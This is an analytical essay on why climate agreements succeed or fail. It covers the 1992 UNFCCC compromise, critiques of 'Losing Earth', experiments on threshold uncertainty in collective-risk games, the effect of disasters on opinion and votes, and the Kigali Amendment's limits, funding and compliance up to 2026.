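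The compromise became Article 4.2 of the UNFCCC, whose drafters put the date and the emissions level in separate paragraphs. In the first, developed countries recognise that a return to unspecified "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade would contribute to the goal. In the second, they undertake to report on their policies "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels", but with no deadline. Together, the paragraphs suggest a return to 1990 levels by 2000, but a lawyer reading them separately would find a duty to adopt policies and report on them, not to reach any level.

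Developing countries took little part in the dispute over the proposed limits, since none applied to them. They argued that the industrialised countries had caused the problem, and India proposed that any commitments by developing countries be matched by funding. The United States had resisted such payments, partly because Darman and Sununu feared setting a precedent. In February 1992 it gave way and offered $75 million, most of it for an international environment fund and the rest to help poorer countries measure their emissions.

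Governments adopted the convention on 9 May 1992, and 154 signed it in Rio. The US Senate consented by 92 votes to 0, according to the National Security Archive, and the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify. By 2000, US emissions were about 14% above their 1990 level. The European Union's emissions were slightly below their 1990 level, largely because of the closures in eastern Germany and Britain's switch from coal to gas.

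### The quarrel over "Losing Earth"

Rich, who ended his story at Noordwijk, argued that neither the oil industry nor the Republican Party had stood in the way during the preceding decade. He blamed human nature, particularly people's reluctance to give up comfort now for the sake of a distant future. Klein (2018), in *Capitalism Killed Our Climate Momentum, Not “Human Nature”*, called the article "spectacularly wrong in its central thesis". Gavin (2018), in *Musing about Losing Earth*, a round-up of replies on the blog RealClimate, quotes her alternative explanation that governments took up the problem just as free-market economics was sweeping through them. Hecht and Tirpak nearly agree with her about Washington, tracing the American preference for voluntary targets to Republican views on regulation. But Bush's Republicans had also supported the binding ozone treaty, so their ideology did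 not rule out every environmental obligation.

Rich's defence of the oil industry is the weakest part of his case. In a reply summarised by The New Republic, Robinson Meyer of The Atlantic pointed out that Rich himself describes how President Reagan cut climate research and expanded coal mining on public land. Benjamin Franta, a historian of science, added that the American Petroleum Institute was publicly playing down the danger as early as 1980. Still, no one has shown that oil companies organised the American refusal at Noordwijk. Skeptical Science argues that they did not need to, because even a successful conference would have been only a first step towards cutting emissions. That may well be right, though the companies would have looked just as passive if they had not yet been paying attention.

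Kate Aronoff in The Nation and Jacobin's *How Not to Talk About Climate Change* (2018) object that Rich follows a small group of Americans and draws conclusions about humanity. This seems to me the most damaging objection.

At the Noordwijk conference in 1989, the Dutch and some other governments wanted a date for stabilizing carbon dioxide emissions, while the Americans and others refused to set one. Short-sightedness common to all people might explain why every government offered too little, but it cannot explain why the Dutch and the Americans offered different amounts.

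Mother Jones (2018) complains that Rich never asks whether a treaty would have changed how China and India used fossil fuels. Most of the growth in emissions since 1990 has come from countries that no proposal of the time would have limited, above all China. Rich's defenders could reply that a freeze would have pushed wealthy countries to develop wind and solar power sooner, making both cheaper for everyone. Hale's account of wind power makes that plausible, but a freeze that Germany and Britain could meet by closing old factories and switching to gas might have done little for either technology.

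Rich has a point about the years before 1988. Emily Atkin, in the New Republic, accepts most of the criticism but thinks the Florida meeting of 1980 failed because of how people think about the future, since neither the party nor the industry had to intervene to stop it. A harsher post on the blog Angry Bear argues that "human nature" can explain any outcome, and that Klein's "capitalism" is hardly a better explanation.

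### How the four views fare

If the main obstacle was that the harm was hard to see, governments should have talked but avoided expensive commitments, and they did avoid them. This view also explains why the politics moved so quickly in the hot summer of 1988, and why Sununu and the British could use doubts about the models as a reason to wait. It explains the differences between countries less well. The Dutch could see no more damage than people in Washington could, although living in a country partly below sea level may have made it easier to imagine.

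If free riding were the main obstacle, the largest countries should have been the most willing to act, as explained earlier. But at Noordwijk the United States and the Soviet Union refused, while smaller countries pressed for more. The American officials whose arguments are on record talked about the climate models and the cost at home, and said little about cheating by other countries. The better evidence for the free-riding explanation comes from Europe, where governments announced targets on their own but would not impose a carbon tax unless their competitors did the same.

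The theory of organised opposition fits poorly because the opposition was hardly organised; the Global Climate Coalition dates only from 1989. The broader claim that climate policy is decided inside countries fits very well. Two groups of officials in one administration read the same science and faced the same foreign governments but wanted different things, and the American position moved with the balance between them. Industry's influence is easiest to see in a parallel dispute over ozone, where Reilly had business allies he lacked on climate. In 1990 Darman and Sununu opposed a fund to help poorer countries replace the chemicals that destroy ozone, and Bush overruled them after Reilly and the heads of several large companies appealed to him.

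On the remaining view, that a regime can work without binding states, the weak text of 1992 was a reasonable start. Nearly every government joined, including the United States, which would have refused a target, and the text set up the reporting on which every later agreement depends. A stricter treaty would have had to get through the US Senate, which passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution in 1997. But governments also turned down the procedure that this view recommends. In 1991 Japan, with British and French support, proposed that each country state what it would do and let the others review it periodically. Environmental groups called this "hedge and retreat", and the developing countries declared it dead. Governments adopted something very similar in Paris in 2015.

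## Does greater certainty or visible damage change behaviour?

The drought of 1988 helped put warming on the political agenda within weeks, yet four years later governments signed a treaty with no firm target. They might have agreed to more if they had seen more damage, been surer of its cause, or known how much more warming would bring disaster. Economists have studied the last of these, mostly in laboratory experiments with students and small sums of money. Evidence on the first two comes from polls, elections and what governments did after floods and fires.

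### A catastrophe at a known point

In the hundred-country example of free riding, a cut costs the country that makes it 2.5 and gives every country a benefit of 1, so nobody cuts. The result can change if a catastrophe would also cost every country 10 unless all hundred cut. If the other 99 are cutting, the last country would save 2.5 by not cutting but lose 11, so it cuts without any threat of a penalty.

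If the same country expects several others not to cut, its own cut cannot prevent the catastrophe, so it does not cut either. There are therefore two stable outcomes. Either every country cuts and gets 97.5, or none does and each loses 10. Every country prefers the first outcome and will cut if it trusts the others to do the same. This is a coordination game, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, and treaties solve such problems well.

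Suppose instead that scientists know only that between 81 and 100 countries must cut, with each number equally likely. If the other 99 cut, the hundredth country's cut lowers its chance of losing 10 by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5. With the ordinary benefit of 1, the country gains 1.5 from a cut that costs 2.5, so it does better by free riding, even though its cut is worth 150 to the world as a whole. Each of the other 99 faces the same incentive. The country would gain from cutting only if the range held six possible numbers or fewer, or if the catastrophe cost each country more than 30.

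Barrett (2013) proved the general result in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, using costs that rise as countries cut more deeply. In his example, twenty countries must together cut 600 units to avoid a catastrophe. If they know this threshold, a loss of 421 to each country is enough to keep them all in the treaty. If the threshold could lie anywhere from 590 to 610, the loss to each must reach 8,703 before they will remove the danger voluntarily. Yet removing it is worthwhile for the world as a whole once the loss to each country reaches 50 in the first case or 55 in the second.

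Uncertainty about the size of the damage matters much less in his model. If the loss in the hundred-country example were either zero or 20 with equal odds, a country that weighs the odds would treat it as 10, and nothing would change. His example of a known threshold with unknown damage is the millennium bug. Governments and companies knew the date on which old computer programs might fail but not how bad the failures would be, and they spent heavily to prepare. The parallel is loose, though, because a bank that repaired its own computers kept most of the benefit. He also jokingly suggests that a Doomsday Machine set to go off at a fixed concentration of greenhouse gases would solve the collective action problem.

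### How likely the loss has to be

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, ran a game with a known threshold. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds they paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to one another. If the group collected €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, each player lost the remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which varied by group. Five of the ten groups facing a 90% risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

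The failures at low risk were sensible. At a 10% risk, a player who pays nothing keeps €36 on average, whereas one who pays a fair share keeps €20. At 50%, the two choices are worth the same. The 90% risk is the only one at which it is clearly better for everyone to pay, since paying nothing is then worth €4, but half the groups still failed.

Barrett thinks those groups failed because they weren't allowed to talk, and that a treaty would have let them avert the loss. Suppose one of the six players, each standing for a country, leaves such a treaty. It would still pay up to €36 of its €40 to avert the loss, because otherwise it expects to keep only €4. The other five know this, so they pay €84 between them and leave the last €36 to the player that left. That player pays €36 instead of the €20 it would have paid under the treaty and keeps only €4, while the others keep €23.20 each.

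Later experiments partly support him. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (2015), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues let the players make non-binding proposals and pledges. Every group that knew the threshold reached it, while groups that did not know it generally did worse.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg found that players cooperated about as well when they did not know how large the loss would be as when they did, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold for triggering the loss lay. The study did not show how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to cause this collapse.

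Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested whether certainty about a threshold changes behaviour, using 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in one treatment, and in the other four it could lie anywhere in a range centred on 150.

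In their theory, behaviour should change when the range of possible thresholds is 15.8 chips wide. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50, so buying it pays. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, so buying it doesn't pay.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
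|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 treatment, the six groups that bought too few chips to be safe still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the next two treatments no group had any chance, and in the widest a single group had a 7% chance. Many players on the far side of the dividing line bought the ten cheap chips, although theory had predicted they would buy nothing. They did the easy part and left the rest undone, much as governments have. Players who knew the threshold mostly pledged what they meant to pay, while those facing wide uncertainty used high pledges to encourage others to pay.

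### Warnings that arrive halfway

Scientists hope to detect some tipping points in advance. A system close to tipping recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and they may be able to measure it in an ice sheet or an ocean current. If so, the range of possible thresholds would narrow as the system approached tipping.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether such news would come too late. They put 240 people in Western Australia into groups of six and gave them a game much like Milinski's, with 40 dollars each and a 90% loss for missing the target. Some groups knew that the target was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between zero and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had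 narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 had no effect, but narrowing it to $108–132 raised contributions sharply and more than doubled the chance of avoiding the loss, though not reliably.

Real warnings may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. The same three researchers simulated this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, with 750 players in groups of five. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned that it was close to 150. These groups contributed much more than groups that received no warning, but no more than groups that had faced the higher uncertain range from the start. The warning may not have been enough to stop them overshooting the new threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues compare this to countries that aim for 2°C and learn midway that the real limit is closer to 1.5°C.

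One of their results also conflicts with the earlier experiments. Players who knew only that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens contributed about as much as players who knew it was exactly 100. Uncertainty reduced contributions only when the target was harder, at around 150 of the 200 tokens the group owned. Uncertainty may therefore reduce contributions most when the target is high, although that would need testing with the possible loss kept in proportion. But in experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review, players who faced a threshold they couldn't locate still contributed more than players who faced only gradual damage.

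### Unequal players

Rich countries have produced most emissions. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) built this history into Milinski's game in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. Their 240 students played in groups of six, with a known target of €120 and a 50% risk of losing everything if they missed it. A computer set the players' payments in the first three rounds. In the equal version, everyone paid €2 a round. In the unequal version, three players paid €4 a round and entered the fourth round with €28, while the other three paid nothing and entered it with €40.

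Five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal ones. When players could announce their intentions twice during the game, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded. With ten groups per treatment, some of these gaps could easily be chance, and the statistical evidence for the rise from two to six is weak. Early payments by rich players were more clearly linked to success. In unequal groups that succeeded, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players, but only 62% of the rich, agreed that the rich should have paid more.

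The equal groups also did much better than Milinski's groups had at the same 50% risk, probably because of the forced payments. Once a player has put in €6, giving up is worth €17 on average and carrying on is worth €20, whereas in the original game the two were equal. This offers some encouragement to those who hope that modest early commitments will lead to larger ones.

Poorer players sometimes make up for what richer ones don't contribute. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version of the game in which players started with between €20 and €60, and those with the least carried a disproportionate share of the burden. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports a similar pattern. Tavoni's poor players were less willing to do this, perhaps because they had watched the rich contribute nothing at the start. Communication doesn't change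 everyone's behaviour. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could share their mood and expectations kept paying even when their group had fallen behind, but the committed free riders among them paid no more than before.

### What students can show about states

These games can show whether people who understand a change in incentives respond to it. The Magdeburg students answered control questions and played five practice rounds first, and they behaved very differently on either side of a dividing line calculated in advance. That is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but it doesn't show that finance ministers see climate change as a game with a threshold.

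Some differences between the experiments and real climate negotiations make cooperation look easier than it is. The students who paid were the same people who stood to lose, and they learned the outcome within the hour. By contrast, Barrett cites an estimate that losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by two to seven metres over three hundred to more than a thousand years. All the players in a group also faced the same proportional loss, and none had oil reserves to protect. Tavoni and colleagues also urge caution because many effects of warming will be gradual, which may serve as a warning but also makes free riding more tempting.

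Other differences, however, should make cooperation easier for states than for the students. The students played anonymously and only once, while diplomats know one another, meet every year and have staff to explain the incentives to them. States can also make side payments and write treaties, and most of the players could do neither.

Governments also do not decide as one person. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) tried to reflect this by dividing groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three. As the title suggests, the most successful strategies pushed other countries into paying more. Such experiments are still rare, and one that included voters, lobbies and a change of government could not be run in a single short session.

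### Weather, opinion and votes

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly asked whether bad weather changes people's views on climate change. In *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, Howe, Marlon, Mildenberger and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperature and extreme events. The results were hard to compare because the studies measured weather and opinion in so many different ways.

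Many surveys ask people whether they have experienced unusual weather, but people who already believe in warming are more likely to say yes, so the belief may be causing the reported experience. Studies that use thermometer records avoid this problem and usually find small effects. Egan and Mullin (2012), in *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes*, estimated that when the past week had been about 1.7°C warmer than normal, Americans were one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of warming. The effect soon faded, as Weber's account of volatile worry would predict.

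Voting is a better test than a survey because the voter is accepting a cost. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) compared California neighbourhoods before and after wildfires. Support for costly climate measures on the ballot rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people within five kilometres of a recent fire. There was almost no effect beyond fifteen kilometres or in Republican areas.

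The last result is the most informative one here because fire damage is highly visible and occurred in both kinds of neighbourhood, yet it changed votes mainly where people already accepted that warming had something to do with the fires. A five-point shift could decide a close referendum, but people living next to a fire are a tiny minority of voters in a national election.

Disasters have not reliably changed what governments do about emissions. In July 2021 floods killed more than 180 people in Germany, a rich country with a strong Green party. Within six weeks World Weather Attribution, an international group of climate scientists, estimated that warming had made such rain 1.2 to 9 times more likely. The government set up a reconstruction fund of up to €30 billion but did not tighten its emissions target in response. Parliament had already raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from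 55% to 65% three weeks before the flood, because the constitutional court had ruled in April that the old law was inadequate. The Greens won 14.8% of the vote in September's election, well above their previous result but below their polling in the spring.

Australia offers somewhat better evidence that disasters can change policy. After the 2019–20 fires burned over 24 million hectares, Scott Morrison's conservative government left its 2030 emissions target unchanged. Voters replaced that government in 2022, and the new Labor government raised the target from a cut of 26–28% to one of 43%. The fires may have contributed to this change through the election, in which independents who campaigned on climate took several seats from Morrison's party. But those seats were mostly in prosperous city suburbs that had been exposed to the smoke but not the flames, and voters had other complaints about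 Morrison.

Communities that respond to extreme weather tend to do so by protecting themselves. Giordono, Boudet and Gard-Murray (2020), in *Local adaptation policy responses to extreme weather events*, compared 15 American communities that had suffered extreme weather. A severe event was necessary but not sufficient for a forward-looking policy, which in these cases meant preparing for the next storm rather than cutting emissions. Democratic communities also needed concentrated media attention, and Republican ones needed to have had other unusual weather recently.

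### Support that people underestimate

Governments already have broad public support for stronger climate action. Andre, Boneva, Chopra and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, and found that 89% wanted their government to do more and 69% said they would give 1% of their monthly income to fight global warming.

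It is easy to tell an interviewer you would give 1% of your income, a modest sum, when you don't have to pay it. Even so, such lopsided answers make it hard to argue that climate policy is weak because the public is indifferent. More likely, support is broad but shallow, and it weakens when a particular tax or wind farm is proposed and its opponents are better organised than its supporters.

Respondents also underestimated their fellow citizens, guessing that only 43% would give the 1%, which is 26 points too low. This error would matter a great deal in a coordination game, where people stay out if they expect others to. Correcting it would be far easier and less harmful than waiting for a disaster, but it is unclear whether doing so would change laws as well as survey answers.

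### After the line at 1.5°C

In January 2025 the World Meteorological Organization announced that 2024 had been about 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times, making it the first calendar year above the 1.5°C limit that governments had named in Paris. If that limit had worked like the thresholds in the games, there should have been a rush to act before it was crossed, or alarm at the news that it had been.

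Ten days later President Trump ordered the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Only about a dozen countries met the February deadline for new pledges. China promised its first absolute emissions cut, of 7 to 10% from its peak by 2035, and the European Union eventually settled on a range of 66.25 to 72.5% below 1990 levels. Together the new pledges fall far short of what is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, and governments have mostly responded to crossing that threshold by discussing how long to remain above it.

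Part of the explanation is that the Paris goal refers to a long-term average, so a single hot year does not breach it. The larger reason is that 1.5°C was never a known threshold in Barrett's sense. Diplomats agreed on the number, but their agreement did not determine the temperature at which an ice sheet tips. Nobody could say what would happen on the day the world reached 1.5°C, and nothing in particular did. Copenhagen's 2°C target had the same weakness.

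Luers and Sklar (2013) argue that the search for a single line has become an obstacle. In their view, it turned climate change into an abstract struggle to "save the planet", remote from present risks, and separated efforts to cut emissions from efforts to adapt. The experiments suggest this goes too far, since players contribute more with even a vague line than with none. But the criticism fits what happened after 2024, when people could easily conclude that the deadline had passed without catastrophe.

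### Seeing the damage, knowing its cause, locating the line

Visible damage sways some voters, mostly those living nearby, and seldom for long. Which of them it sways depends on whether they know the cause, as in California. Governments have long known the cause, and the German flood shows that even a quick estimate of warming's part in a particular disaster need not change the national target. Better attribution may matter more for compensation claims in court.

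Of the three, only knowing where the danger line lies changes what a country gains by doing its share, so only this knowledge works directly against free riding. In the laboratory its effect is large, but climate science is less able to supply it than the other two. Barrett and Dannenberg cite evidence that the polar ice sheets tipped in the distant past at between 350 and 550 parts of carbon dioxide per million, and the air now holds more than 425. In their game, cooperation failed even when the range was only 140 to 160.

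Early warnings might narrow the range, but they can be false, and they become clear only as the system nears its tipping point, when the cuts needed to avoid crossing it would be sudden and very expensive. Knowing the exact threshold would also do little to reduce opposition inside countries. An oil company that would lose its reserves at 1.4°C would still lose them if everyone knew that disaster begins at 1.9°C, although a government might find it easier to overrule the company.

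Barrett advises negotiators to prefer agreements that would work even if nobody ever learned where the threshold was, such as the ozone treaty with its trade restrictions.

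## The Kigali Amendment: a binding climate agreement without a disaster

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that Barrett recommends as a model, now also limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of greenhouse gases that carry heat out of refrigerators and air conditioners. Companies adopted HFCs from the 1990s because they do not harm the ozone layer, but over a century a tonne of HFC-134a, one of the most common, warms the planet as much as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2009 two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed adding HFCs to the Protocol, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Governments agreed on 15 October 2016, after a final all-night session in Kigali, the capital of Rwanda. Nobody had blamed a disaster on a refrigerant during the seven years of talks.

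### What governments agreed in 2016

The Kigali Amendment limits each country's production and consumption of HFCs, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. It sets no general limit on leaks. The limits weight each gas by its warming effect, so a country can stay within them by switching from a strong HFC to a weaker one. Some use can continue indefinitely.

The treaty text, in FCDO's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), sets four schedules. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* lists the countries that follow the two less common ones. The limits in the table are percentages of each country's baseline.

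| Countries | Baseline years | First limit | Later limits | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2011–13 | 90% from 2019 | 60% from 2024, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–13 | 95% from 2020 | 65% from 2025, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | 100% from 2024 | 90% from 2029, 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 20% from 2045 |
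| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf monarchies | 2024–26 | 100% from 2028 | 90% from 2032, 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 | 15% from 2047 |

Each country's baseline is higher than its average HFC use in the baseline years, because it also includes part of the country's baseline for HCFCs. These are an older generation of refrigerants that many companies were still replacing with HFCs. Rich countries add 15% of their HCFC baseline, Russia's group 25% and developing countries 65%. Suppose a developing country used 100 units of HFCs a year in 2020–22 and has an HCFC baseline of 60. Its HFC baseline is 100 + 0.65 × 60, or 139, so it could comply with the 2024 freeze while using 39% more HFCs than it did in 2020–22. The first cut, in 2029, would still allow it 125 units. Developing countries' baseline years were also still in the future when delegates chose them, so a country could raise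 its limit by using more HFCs in those years.

### How much warming it avoids

UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft note for the tenth anniversary, projects that the amendment will avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The Indian Express gives a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C for 2100, which it attributes to the UN-backed scientific assessment of ozone depletion. The Secretariat has also advertised "up to 1°C", which makes sense only if manufacturers also make cooling equipment more efficient. A briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, relies on that assumption, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The amendment encourages efficiency but does not require it.

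Even 0.5°C overstates the amendment's effect, because it compares full compliance with a world that has no HFC rules. The atmospheric scientist Guus Velders and his colleagues, whose 2022 projections the secretariat's note cites, estimated that HFCs would add 0.28 to 0.44°C of warming by 2100 without any controls. The national rules already in force would reduce that to between 0.14 and 0.31°C, and full compliance with Kigali would reduce it to about 0.04°C. The amendment itself would therefore avoid between 0.1 and 0.27°C of warming, provided that the national rules would have stayed in force without it.

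### Tools inherited from the ozone treaty

From 1 January 2033, members must stop trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment. The original Protocol had a similar ban on the older chemicals and on products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out risked losing its foreign suppliers and part of the foreign market for its appliances. A country can avoid the ban without joining if it keeps to the limits and reports its data. The HFC ban is still more than six years away, which may explain why some governments are in no hurry to join.

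The inducement is the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra cost of complying. Rich countries have paid into it since 1991, and a committee with equal numbers of members from rich and developing countries decides how to spend the money. If a factory would have spent $5 million on a new air-conditioner line anyway, and a line that can safely handle propane costs $6 million, the fund can pay the extra $1 million. At Kigali, governments agreed that eligible costs would include patents and royalties, the profits that chemical plants lose by closing, and compensation for their workers. Much of this money would go to people who might otherwise have lobbied against the agreement.

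A government that expects to miss a limit can report itself to a ten-member committee, which usually proposes a timetable for returning to compliance and may recommend financial help. The full membership can issue a caution or suspend a country's trading rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would not stop making ozone-destroying chemicals by the deadline. The members restricted its exports, and donors paid to close its plants, which stopped production in 2000. Under this procedure, members could both penalize Russia and help it comply, whereas Kyoto's deduction hurt only countries that accepted a new target. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that members adopted nine decisions under the procedure that year, covering the whole Protocol.

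Members can also change the limits as technology improves. A panel of technical and economic experts reviewed the alternatives to HFCs in 2022 and must do so again every five years. If members can't reach consensus, they can tighten or loosen the schedule for any listed chemical by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority includes most of the rich countries voting and most of the developing countries voting. The new limits then bind every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment. The UNFCCC has no comparable voting rule.

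### Why firms and governments accepted it

A few chemical companies make nearly all the world's HFCs, so governments can enforce a limit at factories and ports. Many of these companies also had substitutes to sell. In 2006 the European Union barred refrigerants with a strong warming effect from the air conditioning of new car models, starting in 2011. Honeywell and DuPont responded by developing and patenting HFO-1234yf, whose warming effect is close to that of carbon dioxide. A company with a patented substitute gains when the law phases out the old product, so HFC producers that might have fought the amendment had reason to support it.

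Other substitutes were already on the market. Isobutane is now the main climate-friendly option for household refrigerators, ammonia has long cooled large food plants, and supermarkets increasingly use carbon dioxide. Some of these gases are flammable or toxic, so manufacturers had to redesign machines and retrain technicians, but they did not have to invent a new cooling method.

Patents were an obstacle for companies in developing countries, which feared having to pay royalties to Western competitors. The promise that the fund would cover those costs helped, as did a provision letting each country choose its own technologies.

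Several rich governments had already restricted HFCs at home. The EU had cut its consumption by 72% by 2024, according to the secretariat, while Kigali required only 40%. The amendment therefore required no cuts beyond those the EU was already making, like the whaling quotas that matched what the industry wanted to catch. The EU benefited mainly from the obligations that other countries accepted.

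The hottest countries worried that the alternatives would fail when people needed cooling most, since some work less well in extreme heat. Ten of them got the schedule with the latest deadlines. The 2016 decision also let 34 countries apply for an exemption for three kinds of air conditioner, initially for four years. To qualify, a country must have had a peak monthly average temperature above 35°C for at least two months a year over ten consecutive years. The fund does not pay for equipment under the exemption. By the end of 2025 no country had made full use of it, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*. Nine of the 34 will not have to freeze consumption until 2028, so demand for the exemption may still come, but so far it has removed an objection with almost no harm to the climate.

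### The American vote

In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which orders an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036, and President Trump signed it as part of a large spending bill. Its main sponsors in the Senate were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, both from states where the chemical industry is important. On 21 September 2022 the Senate consented to the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

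That day the senators also voted 96 to 0 to declare that China should no longer be treated as a developing country under the Protocol. The same complaint was behind the Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997, but in 2022 it did not stop the senators from approving the amendment, even though China had until 2045 to make its full cuts. American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they expected it to help their exports, and staying out would eventually have exposed them to the trade ban. Congress had already imposed the cuts by domestic law, so ratifying cost American companies little more.

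### Where it stands in 2026

allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment by November 2026. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) gives a count of 169 a year earlier. The 22 members that have not ratified include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Algeria and Ukraine. Saudi Arabia has joined the amendment, although it resists any mention of fossil fuels in climate texts. The United States has remained a party to the amendment while leaving the Paris Agreement.

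World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The secretariat reports that all but one of the rich members met their first two limits, and that almost all the developing countries due to freeze consumption in 2024 did so, a few of them after correcting errors in their baselines. Developing countries as a group passed their peak in 2022, which the secretariat calls "a significant achievement" because it came before any obligation on them took effect. But 2022 was also the last baseline year for most of them, so some of the peak may reflect companies using or stockpiling more while doing so still raised their country's limit. The first cut required of developing countries comes in 2029 and will be a better test.

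Funding is falling. Rich countries provided the fund with a record $965 million for 2024–26. For 2027–29 the technical panel estimated needs of $1.23 to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but members agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. American delegates had argued in 2025 that the previous sum was too high and that little more than half of it would be spent, as EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* reported. The size of the leftover partly supports them, but the new total covers at most 57% of the estimated need as developing countries' first HFC cuts approach.

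In the United States, the Trump administration has loosened some HFC rules and kept others. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) allows many new supermarket systems to use refrigerants with up to 1,400 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide until 2032, up from an earlier limit of 150 or 300. It also removes the deadline for installing older home air conditioners already in stock. The agency estimates that the delays will add 68.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2050 (Resnick, *EPA Delays HFC Refrigeration Deadlines, Scraps R-410A Installation Cutoff*). That is less than a thousandth of the 80 billion tonnes that the secretariat expects Kigali to prevent by 2050.

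The industry split over the change. Several groups had petitioned or sued for relief from the old rule (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule*, 2026). The distributors' association opposed loosening it for supermarkets and cold stores, because that would raise demand for HFCs while the law was shrinking the supply (Contracting Business, *EPA Revises Refrigerant Rules, Ends R-410A Installation Deadline*). In July the environmental group NRDC asked a federal appeals court to review the new rule (NRDC, 2026). Kigali requires limits only on national totals, not on particular kinds of equipment, and the EPA has kept the national phase-down.

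The more serious problem is HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22 that is 14,800 times as strong a greenhouse gas as carbon dioxide. Since 2020 members have had to destroy it "to the extent practicable". *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley et al., 2020) estimates from air measurements that the world released about 15,900 tonnes of it in 2018, a record, although China and India had reported eliminating nearly all of their emissions. That is equivalent to about 235 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than three times what the American change is expected to add over 25 years. Emissions have since fallen but are still well above the reported figures, according to the EIA. The 2016 deal allowed the fund to pay for destroying HFC-23, so the remaining emissions suggest poor monitoring or weak national enforcement more than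 high costs.

Smuggling also undermines the reported HFC totals, because good compliance figures can leave out gas that governments don't count. The EU's quotas had made legal gas expensive, and the EIA estimated in 2021 that illegal HFCs entering the EU could amount to 20 to 30% of the legal trade. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* describes illegal and mislabelled refrigerants on sale across Africa, which can endanger technicians. African governments proposed better licensing and customs training at the November meeting.

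### Was the harm already visible, or the cure cheap?

Warming from refrigerants is as gradual and diffuse as any other warming. The Kigali Amendment should avoid 0.1°C by mid-century, the same amount that UN estimates attribute to the American exit from the Paris Agreement, and nobody will be able to see either effect. Yet 176 members accepted numerical limits with dates. If governments accepted costly obligations only when worried voters or officials pushed them, they would not have agreed to Kigali, unless the worry came from an earlier scare or the obligations were not really costly.

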